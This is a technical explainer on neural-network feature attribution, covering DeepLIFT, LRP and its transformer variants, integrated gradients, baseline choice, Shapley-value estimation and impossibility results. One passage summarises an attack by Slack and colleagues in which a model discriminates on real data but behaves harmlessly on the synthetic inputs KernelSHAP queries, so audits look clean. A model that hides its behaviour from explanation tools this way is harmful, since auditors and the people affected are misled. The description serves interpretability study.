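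The DeepLIFT paper's second test used a network trained to detect binding sites for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in simulated DNA sequences. When the task was to tell whether both sites were present, Rescale, integrated gradients and gradient × input sometimes gave the TAL1 site no positive credit. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this, and keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers reduced the noise. These are small networks, and the evidence for RevealCancel comes from tasks that resemble the minimum function, which it handles well.

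Summation-to-delta also limits the total credit when the output saturates. Suppose the output is a probability, the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets a credit of about 0.5. At (100, 100) each input gets only about 0.25, although each adds twice as much to the logit as x₁ did at (50, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the logit.

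### Two complete answers for one function

Sundararajan and colleagues use a pair of small networks to show how far these rules depend on a network's internal layout:

- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The networks compute the same function. When x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. When x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both outputs are 0. Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the credits must sum to 1.

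In network A, Rescale gives both inner ReLUs a multiplier of 1, because their outputs go from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 1, as their inputs do. The input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The credit of x₁ is 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5, and the credit of x₂ is 1 × (−1) × ½ = −0.5.

In network B, the input of the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) goes from −1 to 2, a change of 3, while its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The credit of x₁ is 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2, and the credit of x₂ is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1.

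Both pairs sum to 1. They differ because Rescale spreads the change that a ReLU cuts off over all of that ReLU's inputs. In network A the outer ReLU cuts off the change, which affects the attributions of both x₁ and x₂, whereas in network B the cutoff happens in a unit that only x₁ feeds.

The two networks therefore show that Rescale violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get identical attributions. Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same result however the function is broken into steps. Integrated gradients are built from gradients, so they satisfy it too and give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. Multipliers over finite steps have no such chain rule once a unit has several inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a formula for a single chain of quantities, but the ratios in such a chain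 cancel, so the formula does not demonstrate it.

The axiom matters in practice because two training runs can end with different weights that compute the same function, and under Rescale the explanation could then depend on which run an engineer kept. The credits under four rules are as follows.

| Rule | Network A | Network B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |
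| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| LRP, bias share divided equally among inputs | 2.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 | 1 |

The basic LRP rule gives both networks the same attributions, because on ReLU networks it equals gradient × input, but these attributions have the wrong sum. Dividing the bias share among the inputs corrects the sum but makes the two networks' attributions differ. Sundararajan and colleagues report that a 2016 version of LRP also gives the two networks different attributions.

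RevealCancel gives the same credits for both networks in this pair, but it can give different credits for other networks that compute the same function. For example, a network can compute the smallest of three numbers as min(x₁, min(x₂, x₃)) or as min(min(x₁, x₂), x₃). At (3, 2, 1) with a baseline of zero and a separate unit for the inner minimum, RevealCancel gives credits of (½, ¼, ¼) for the first formula and (¼, ¼, ½) for the second.

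Much of the disagreement between these methods disappears in ReLU networks without biases. Sarpong and Commey list the epsilon rule and gradient × input among the methods that give the same attributions in these networks. With a baseline of zero, Rescale and integrated gradients give those attributions too, because scaling the input up from zero scales every activation by the same factor and leaves the gradient unchanged.

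### What breaks conservation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that the original rules do not cover. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. An attention head replaces these vectors with weighted averages of them:

yⱼ = p₁ⱼx₁ + p₂ⱼx₂ + … + pₙⱼxₙ.

The weights pᵢⱼ come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Each score is the product of a query, computed from the token receiving information, and a key, computed from a token that may supply it.

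The rules of Bach and colleagues apply only to units whose value depends on a sum of terms, each determined by a single input. In an attention head, each term is a vector multiplied by a weight that depends on all the tokens. For this reason, *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes the original LRP as not directly applicable to transformers.

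Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated in *XAI for Transformers* how much relevance the standard approach gains or loses. They rewrote gradient × input as a rule for passing relevance from one layer to the next, then compared the total relevance entering each component with the total leaving it.

Products inflate the total. If y = p × x, gradient × input gives p a credit of p × x and x the same credit, so the credits sum to 2y. In an attention head the excess also depends on the softmax. Ali and colleagues prove that, if the scores and the token vectors each average to zero under the attention weights, the relevance entering the head from below equals the relevance at its output plus

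2 × [sum over j of Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂F/∂yⱼ].

Here Covⱼ(q, x) measures how the scores and the token vectors vary together under the weights for output j. The factor 2 arises because each score is a product, and gradient × input assigns the full product to the query and again to the key. The covariance is unlikely to be zero, since the network computes the scores from the token vectors. A head can receive too much or too little of the explanation, depending on the sign of the covariance.

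Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant c inside the square root to prevent division by zero. Ali and colleagues show that only a fraction 1 − Var/(c + Var) of the relevance remains after this step, where Var is the variance of the activations. With a variance of 1 and c = 0.01, about 1% is left. This happens because doubling all the activations barely changes the normalised output, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero.

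### Rules that restore the total

Ali and colleagues restore conservation in both components by treating the attention weights pᵢⱼ and the factor that divides by the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants. Both operations are then linear, so the basic LRP rule for linear layers conserves relevance through them. In code, the method blocks the gradient through the frozen quantities and runs gradient × input, which takes no longer than without the frozen quantities.

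The drawback is that the queries get no relevance, so the explanation covers the information that a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. Ali and colleagues report that their rules beat the existing methods on most of their tasks, including sentiment classification, digit recognition and predicting whether molecules bind to an enzyme.

Freezing these two quantities doesn't fully restore completeness. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations had no rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. A plain gradient preserves total relevance across a ReLU but not across the smoother functions that many transformers use. The identity rule fixes this by passing a unit's relevance through its activation function unchanged.

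AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also sends relevance to the queries and keys. Its rule for products gives each factor half of the relevance. If y = p × x has a relevance of 2, gradient × input gives 2 to each factor, Ali and colleagues give 0 to p and 2 to x, and AttnLRP gives 1 to each. The last two divisions both conserve relevance, so conservation doesn't determine whether an attention weight deserves credit.

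Later work has made such rules easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a program that works backwards through the graph of elementary operations recorded by automatic-differentiation software. It therefore does not depend on a particular architecture. If a node's incoming relevance is still undetermined, the program stores the node's forward computation and distribution rule and passes on a placeholder.

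*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) estimates how strongly each variable influences a forecast, using a version of relevance propagation close to AttnLRP that needs one backward pass with altered gradients. It averages the absolute relevances over many inputs, which is reasonable for ranking variables, but the absolute values no longer sum to the output.

### The relevance of position

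Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) claim in *Revisiting LRP* that all earlier LRP methods for transformers dropped the relevance of positional encodings. Transformers need these encodings because attention by itself ignores token order. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including the LLaMA language models, use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position.

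Bakish and colleagues apply the epsilon rule for sums to position vectors added at the input. If a coordinate is 3 in the token's vector and 1 in the position vector, a relevance of 2 splits into about 1.5 for the token and 0.5 for the position. Keeping only the token's part loses a quarter of that relevance. Whether this violates conservation depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues summed relevance over vectors that already included position, so this loss did not arise in their check.

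For rotary encodings, the method gives each rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, and collects these amounts separately for every layer. Bakish and colleagues prove that their rules conserve relevance in this case. They criticize the older rules here for low faithfulness, which they show in a simplified setting that depends on position.

They compared three sets of credits by masking tokens in order of relevance and accumulating the squared error in the model's output. The error under their two test procedures, generation and pruning, was as follows (lower is better).

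| Model and test | AttnLRP | Position only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews, generation | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews, pruning | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews, generation | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews, pruning | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, multiple choice, generation | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
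| LLaMA 3 8B, next word, generation | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

Credits for position alone do about as well as AttnLRP or better, which supports the claim that the older rules missed a real signal. The gains from the full method are uneven. Bakish and colleagues report a 51.41% improvement on Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the position-only credits, and the full method's improvement is about 39%. They also describe the full method as better on every measure, although it is slightly worse than AttnLRP on the Tiny-LLaMA pruning test. On image models, it gained 3.97 points on average when the least relevant patches were masked first. When the most relevant patches were masked first, it did worse than AttnLRP in half the cases, by at most 1.2 points.

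The final scores also do not preserve the total relevance. For each token, Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive relevances, so relevances of 3 and −2 become 3 instead of 1. Their ablation on LLaMA 2 7B suggests that this step matters. Removing the mechanism that collects positive relevance separately for each layer raised the generation error from 6.521 to 7.124 and the pruning error from 6.325 to 7.158, which is worse than AttnLRP's 6.548.

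## Choosing the baseline, and Shapley values

The model f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 3 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the output is already 2, it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both attributions are complete, because 2 + 1 = 3 − 0 and 0 + 1 = 3 − 2. They differ because they compare the input with different baselines. Moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) changes only x₂, so x₁ can't account for any of the change in output.

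The baseline is the only free choice in this example. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that completeness relative to a fixed baseline and Sensitivity(b) together determine the credits of any model that uses a single feature. That feature gets the whole output difference and the others get nothing. Linearity extends the result to sums of such models, so every method with these three properties gives f the same credits for a given baseline.

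When a model's features interact, the baseline can change how attribution is divided among them without changing the total. Sarpong and Commey use the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Its output is 0 at the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the attributions sum to 1 with either one. Integrated gradients give (½, ½) with the first baseline and (0, 1) with the second, so a reader can't tell from the total which baseline the analyst used.

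### Why there has to be a baseline

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring the credits to sum to the output itself, as a way to avoid choosing a baseline, contradicts Sensitivity(b). If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every feature must get zero credit, and the credits sum to 0 instead of 5. The same happens for any nonzero constant.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses no baseline, runs into this conflict when a network outputs a constant 5 from a bias alone. Either the bias keeps the relevance and the input credits don't add up to the output, or the inputs share it and features the network ignores get credit.

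Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and Sensitivity(b) are too restrictive and keep only linearity, partly because a local version of Sensitivity(b) also contradicts completeness. Take a model that outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and a baseline where x₁ is negative. At x₁ = 10, no small change to any feature alters the output, so the local axiom gives every feature zero credit, while completeness requires a total of 1. But plain gradients fail in the same way on flat regions, and few people would want to make that failure an axiom. Specifying a baseline is also enough to remove the contradiction for constant models.

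### Features that match the baseline

Integrated gradients multiply each feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero credit however much the model relies on it. With a black image as the baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, and a model that correctly predicts high risk. If the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction.

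The arithmetic is correct, since blood sugar can't explain a difference in output between two inputs with the same blood sugar. The mistake is using 0 to mean "no information" when a blood sugar of 0 is an alarming measurement.

The number 0 can also have an arbitrary meaning, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates with a feature for gender. Suppose a linear model's output is 10 higher for women than for men. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, a baseline of 0 gives the feature a credit of 10 for a woman and 0 for a man. If the codes are swapped, the same baseline gives 0 for a woman and −10 for a man. If the baseline is the average, and the data have equal numbers of men and women, the credit is 5 for a woman and −5 for a man under either coding.

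Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that readers can treat the credits as shares of the output itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions relative to that photograph would include artefacts of the alteration. For images, they accept both black and random noise, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they use all-zero word vectors. These don't correspond to any real input, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can reasonably represent a word with no importance.

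### Comparing the usual choices

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several baselines on Inception V4, an image classifier. Each one involves a different assumption about what a missing pixel looks like.

| Baseline | Construction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Set every pixel to one colour, usually black | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel as far from its value as the valid range allows | The result still contains much information about the image |
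| Blurred | Blur the image itself | Pixels similar to their neighbours may get too little credit |
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel at random | Some pixels land near their true values by chance and get little credit |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image | Same as for uniform noise |
| Training images | Average the credits over many images from the training data | The credits need more samples to converge |

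Averaging over many draws fixes the chance matches in the noise baselines. The version that averages over training data is called expected gradients.

To test the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images by credit and replaced the highest-ranked ones, either with an average value or with blurred pixels. If the ranking is good, the score for the true class should fall quickly. Training images and uniform noise beat most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels by blurring, which suggests that the result depends partly on whether the baseline and the test remove pixels in the same way. In another test, which replaced a box around the centre of the attribution, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random noise. Sturmfels and colleagues do not conclude which baseline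 is best. Sarpong and Commey cite the article for the claim that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images, but its results don't support a claim that strong.

Attributions can't be validated just by looking at them. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after setting the brightness of each image's top left corner to encode the digit. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced more plausible pictures than expected gradients because it outlined the digits. But the network was relying on the corner, as expected gradients showed and the researchers confirmed by removing the corner.

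Using the data as a baseline has its own problems. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often give too much credit to irrelevant background, although that paper proposes a competing method. Averaging over baselines also doesn't eliminate zero credits. For a linear model, a feature's averaged credit is its weight times its difference from the mean, so height gets no credit when a person is of average height.

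Data baselines make the most sense when no neutral input exists. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* uses them for brain scans, because a resting brain is rarely at zero activity. It computes each attribution with 32 baselines and 32 steps, which takes 1,024 gradients if the analyst evaluates every combination.

### Shapley values

Integrated gradients move all the features from the baseline to the input together. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game, adds them one at a time. It requires, for every group S of players, the payoff v(S) when only that group takes part. When the players are features, v(S) is the model's output with the features in S at their input values and the others removed. The simplest way to remove a feature is to set it to its baseline value. Then v of the empty group is F(x′), and v of all n features is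 F(x).

Now put the features in some order and add them one by one. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all n! orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same features come before feature i gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order of the features. With three features, it is ⅓ when S is empty, ⅙ when S has one feature, and ⅓ when S has two.

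Shapley values are complete because the contributions in any one order telescope. If a joins first, then b, then c, the contributions are

[v(a) − v(∅)] + [v(a, b) − v(a)] + [v(a, b, c) − v(a, b)] = v(a, b, c) − v(∅).

The players' contributions add up to this total in every order, so their averages do too. This axiom is called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies it together with linearity, symmetry (two players who add the same amount to every group get the same credit) and dummy (the counterpart of Sensitivity(b) for players).

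The proof of uniqueness starts from games whose payoff is 1 if all members of a nonempty group T are present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to everyone outside T, and symmetry and efficiency give each member 1/|T|. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the credits for all of them.

Sarpong and Commey also describe Lundberg and Lee's version of this result, from the work on their SHAP family of methods. It replaces the last three axioms with two others. A feature that equals its baseline value must get zero credit. If a change to the model leaves a feature's contribution to every group at least as large as before, its credit must not fall.

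### The smaller of two numbers

For F = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), setting either feature to zero makes the output 0. So v is 0 for the empty group and for each feature alone, and 1 for both together. If x₁ joins first, it contributes 0 and x₂ then contributes 1. In the other order the contributions swap. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½.

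Integrated gradients uses the straight line from baseline to input, whose points are (α, 3α). On this line x₁ is always the smaller number, so the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. x₁ therefore gets a credit of 1 × 1 = 1, and x₂ gets 3 × 0 = 0.

Both pairs sum to 1. The Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 3), so they would be the same at (1, 300). Integrated gradients depend on the slopes between the corners, and they attribute the whole output to the feature that limits it. The pair (1, 0) is more useful to an analyst who wants to know which feature to raise next, while (½, ½) reflects that the output needed both features to leave their baseline values.

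### A sum check that can't fail

Exact Shapley values need the model's output for all 2ⁿ groups of features, which is generally infeasible for more than about 20 features. Programs therefore estimate them, for example by averaging over a random sample of orders. Estimates from sampled orders always satisfy completeness, because the credits from each order add up to the correct total, whereas integrated gradients computed with too few steps can leave a gap. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), a single order gives (0, 1) or (1, 0), so each credit is off by ½ but the total is correct.

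KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, also always gives the correct total, because it fits a weighted linear model to the original model's outputs on a sample of groups, with the total as a fixed constraint. To judge the accuracy of either estimate, an analyst has to repeat the run with other random samples, or with more of them, and see how much the individual credits change. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly, so there is no sampling error to check.

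### Two ways to remove a feature

The axioms determine one rule for a given v, but they don't specify how to compute v from a model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different choices of v give very different credits and argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explanations.

Besides a single baseline, there are two common ways to remove a feature:

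- Independent removal replaces the missing features with values from a randomly drawn example, whatever the values of the remaining features, and averages the output over many draws. It is also called marginal or interventional removal.
- Conditional removal averages the model's output over examples that agree with the input on the remaining features.

The two definitions of v agree when the features are statistically independent. Otherwise they usually give different credits, but the credits have the same total because both definitions set v to the average output when every feature is missing and to F(x) when none is. Checking the sum therefore can't show which definition a program used.

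Suppose x₁ is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. The models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ both output 2 at the input (1, 1) and have an average output of 1, so each model's credits there must sum to 2 − 1 = 1.

| Model | Independent removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| 2x₁ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

The model 2x₁ never uses x₂, yet conditional removal gives x₂ half the credit. Once x₂ is known to be 1, x₁ must be 1 as well, so the average output rises from 1 to 2. The two models have the same output on every input that can occur, so conditional removal gives them the same attributions. Independent removal gives them different attributions because it runs the models on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur.

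*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the model x₁ + x₂ with the same coin flips to argue that conditional removal can mislead. The model 2x₁ is a better example, because for x₁ + x₂ the two kinds of removal give different results only at inputs that never occur in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a similar case, a linear model of several features in which a correlated feature with a coefficient of zero gets as much conditional credit as a feature the model uses.

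### The case against conditional removal

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the model computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. Almost all examples have x = 1 and either y = 1 or y = 2, in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. A very rare example has x = 5 and y = 5, with an output of 25. Knowing either value identifies the rare example, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets the whole difference of about 22.5. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets about 11.25.

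They also report that conditional removal violates linearity. In the same data, y gets a credit of 22.5 in the model y² if it is the only feature, and x gets a credit of 4 in the model x if it is the only feature. In the sum of the two models, each feature gets 13.25. The violation arises because the list of players changes between the games. If both features take part in all three games, the credits are (11.25, 11.25), (2, 2) and (13.25, 13.25), which do add up. This is still a problem in practice, because adding an unused column to the data changes the credits of the other features.

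Conditional removal also works badly with continuous data. If no other example shares any of the input's exact values, fixing any one feature leaves only the input to average over. The first feature in each order then gets the whole output difference, so all the features get equal credit whatever the model computes. These credits still sum to the output difference. An analyst can avoid this problem by averaging over examples with similar values, but the credits then depend on how similar the values must be.

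Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problems on real data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal also gave credit to the seven unused features, while Shapley values with a single baseline gave them zero. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional credits could mislead a fairness analysis by suggesting that a model uses a protected characteristic it ignores.

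### The case for conditional removal

Independent removal runs the model on combinations of values that may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old customer who has held an account for 30 years. Nothing in the model's training ensures sensible outputs for these combinations. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attacker trains a model that discriminates on real data but behaves harmlessly on the artificial combinations, so KernelSHAP's explanations look harmless too.

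Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but it requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas and colleagues estimate this with Gaussian distributions or copulas (functions that describe the dependence between variables separately from each variable's own distribution). Frye and colleagues train a generative model for it. The explanation then depends on a second model, which also needs checking. Janzing and colleagues argue that the question should instead be causal, about what happens when someone sets a feature to a value.

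The dispute is partly about what the credits are for. Independent removal suits questions about the model's own computation, such as whether the code reads a feature, while conditional removal suits questions about how much a feature's value reveals about the output. A protected characteristic that the model ignores can still get conditional credit because it is correlated with features the model uses. This may be useful to an auditor looking for proxies. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using independent removal by default and discussing conditional results when the correlation is meaningful, for example when one column is a function of another.

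Kumar and colleagues criticised Shapley-value explanations in 2020. Sarpong and Commey trace the failures described in this and similar critiques to choices that studies leave unstated. They say the critiques instead present these failures as discoveries about particular methods.

### When the irrelevant feature gets the credit

Stating how features were removed doesn't solve every problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, so both kinds of removal agree, and a model has these outputs:

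| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees it whatever the value of x₂. The average output is 1.5, so the credits must sum to −0.5. If x₁ joins first, the expected output falls from 1.5 to 1, a contribution of −0.5. If it joins after x₂, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, a contribution of 0.5. The average of the two is x₁'s credit, 0. Feature x₂ contributes −1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second, so its credit is −0.5.

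Ranking the features by the size of their credits would put the feature that determines the prediction last. Using the single baseline (0, 0) doesn't fix the ranking, since x₁ then gets a credit of −1 and x₂ gets −2. Both calculations satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. The credits describe how each feature moves the output away from a reference, averaged over the orders in which features can be added. This differs from identifying which features are enough to guarantee the output.

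### Which output to explain

Credits also depend on the scale of the output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared Shapley values for the probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision of the same model. They found differences in the baseline prediction, the signs of the credits and the most important feature. They also found that a feature's credit depends on the variance of its distribution as well as its mean.

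Even in a model with one feature, the feature's credit can change sign between the logit and probability scales. Suppose the feature is the logit itself, and 80% of the baselines have a logit of −1 and 20% have a logit of 4. The average logit is 0, so an input with a logit of −0.2 gets a credit of −0.2. The input's probability is 0.45 and the average probability over the same baselines is 0.41, so its credit on the probability scale is about +0.04.

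### What to report with an attribution

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey has these ten items.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training data, the input and the output being explained, such as a logit or a probability |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the credits before display |
| 3 | The baseline, or the distribution of baselines and the number of samples |
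| 4 | How the method removes features |
| 5 | The path and number of steps, or the way of sampling groups of features |
| 6 | Which axioms the method satisfies with these choices |
| 7 | The approximation error, random seeds and variance |
| 8 | The result of a test with randomised weights or labels |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10 | Known failures that may apply |

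Items 1, 3 and 4 specify the comparison behind the total. In an illustrative report on a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey fill them in as the probability of default, 1,000 reference samples from the training data, and independent removal. Under item 10 they report a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, a sign that independent removal may have produced unrealistic applicants.

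The checklist doesn't list the completeness gap by name, though item 7 covers the error that causes it in integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They think it is correct for an attribution to change with the baseline, and they fault studies that don't name their baseline or that present the credits from one baseline as the only answer.

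## What a correct total leaves open, and how to test for it

An attribution gives each input feature a credit, and completeness imposes a single equation on those credits. With n features, n − 1 credits remain free. For VGG-16, whose input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. An analyst can add any list of n numbers that sums to zero to a complete attribution, and the result is still complete.

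Useless methods can satisfy completeness. A rule that gives the top left pixel the whole output difference and every other pixel nothing produces the correct total for every model, input and baseline. The rule is also linear, and it gives the same credits for any two networks that compute the same function. It violates Symmetry and both Sensitivity axioms, for instance by crediting the top left pixel even when the model ignores it.

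Completeness fixes only the sum of the n credits, so n − 1 of them remain free. The theorems about integrated gradients and Shapley values single out one method by adding axioms that remove this freedom. But a uniquely determined credit can still leave out a lot about the model, even with a single feature, where n − 1 is zero and completeness alone determines the credit.

### One feature, two slopes

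The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so every complete method gives x a credit of 1 in both. At the input, however, f has a slope of +1, while g, which peaks at x = 0.75, has a slope of −1.

Integrated gradients average the slope of g along the path from 0 to 1. The slope falls steadily from 3 to −1, so its average is 1, the same as for f. Every model of the form x + c·x(1 − x) gets a credit of 1, but its slope at the input is 1 − c, which can be any number, depending on c.

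Suppose the output is a loan score and x is a quantity the applicant can change. If the applicant takes the credit of 1 as advice to increase x, following that advice would help them under f but hurt them under g. Researchers call this kind of advice recourse.

### A worst case no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, extended this problem to whole classes of models. They proved that for moderately rich classes, a condition neural networks easily meet, any complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can fail to improve on random guessing about a model's behaviour. Their result requires completeness to hold for every baseline.

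The argument uses additive models, which are sums of separate functions of single features:

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

For such a model, integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent removal both give feature j a credit of fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baselines. The credit therefore depends only on the values of fⱼ at the input and at the baselines. We can give fⱼ any shape within a small distance δ of the input, then choose its values at the baselines to make the credit any number we like.

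This works under two conditions. Some of the baselines must lie farther than δ from the input, since otherwise the shape near the input would determine the average. The class must also contain functions that bend between those baselines and the region near the input. In the loan example, one bend is enough. The model (5/3)x − (8/3)ReLU(x − 0.75) rises from 0 to 1.25 at x = 0.75, then falls with slope −1 to reach 1 at the input. It has the same credit as f and the same slope near the input as −x.

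The usual linearity axiom is slightly too weak for this argument. A contrived rule that gives x₁ its slope at the input and x₂ the rest of the output difference is complete and linear, but it reveals the slope of x₁. To exclude this rule, we must also require that a feature's credit in an additive model depends only on that feature's own function. All the standard complete methods with a fixed baseline meet this requirement.

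Treating the question as a hypothesis test shows the link to guessing. An analyst sees only the credits and must decide whether the model belongs to group A, where the output rises to the right of the input, or to group B, where it falls. If some model in A has the same credits as some model in B, the analyst's rule must give the answer "A" with the same probability p for both. It is then right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always sum to 1, which is the same sum the analyst would get by ignoring the credits and tossing a coin.

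Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to tasks that practitioners care about. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, restate two of them precisely:

- The recourse task compares the model's average output when feature j moves up by at most δ with its average output when the feature moves down by at most δ.
- The spurious-feature task asks whether the output is zero throughout a small interval next to the input, or reaches at least ε somewhere in it.

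For the recourse task with δ = 0.25 and moves drawn uniformly from the interval, f averages 1.125 to the right and 0.875 to the left, while g averages 0.833 to the right and 1.083 to the left. The correct decisions for the two models are therefore opposite, but the credit is 1 for both, so it can't distinguish them.

### Trained networks and direct queries

A worst case may be rare among networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran the recourse and spurious-feature tasks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each dataset and 20 examples. Simpler methods did better than the complete ones in some comparisons and not in others. The experiments show that satisfying the axiom gives no dependable advantage on these tasks, but neither they nor the theorem implies that complete methods are useless on trained networks.

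Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In the loan example, a few evaluations on either side of x = 1 are enough to determine which way to move. The researchers report that once the task is explicit, repeated evaluations can outperform many more complicated methods.

The number of evaluations needed depends on how hard it is to hit the part of the input space that matters. In one of their bounds, a random query is informative with probability 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 9,500, and the number of evaluations comes to about 20,000. Even with that many queries, the chance that none is informative is about 12%. Ten more factors of 0.4 would raise the number to roughly 190 million, whereas integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradients. Direct queries therefore take few evaluations when the question is about moving one feature, but can take very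 many when it is about moving many features at once.

### Is the question fair?

The theorem holds over all models in a rich class and concerns behaviour close to the input. Relaxing either restriction changes the conclusion.

For a linear model, the credit of a feature is its weight times the distance from the baseline, so the sign of the weight can be read off. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to models that are nearly linear. They take any method that is complete, linear and satisfies Sensitivity(b), and show that its credits equal

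(gradient at a chosen point) × (input − baseline) + remainder.

The remainder is the credit the method gives to the model's curvature. They bound it by L·d·M/2 on inputs between 0 and 1, where d is the number of features, M is the model's largest curvature, and L limits how much the credits can change when the model's output changes. For g, the gradient at the input contributes −1 and the remainder contributes +2, for a credit of 1. Here d is 1, M is 4 and L is 2, so the bound is 4. The remainder outweighs the gradient's contribution because g curves sharply between 0 and 1.

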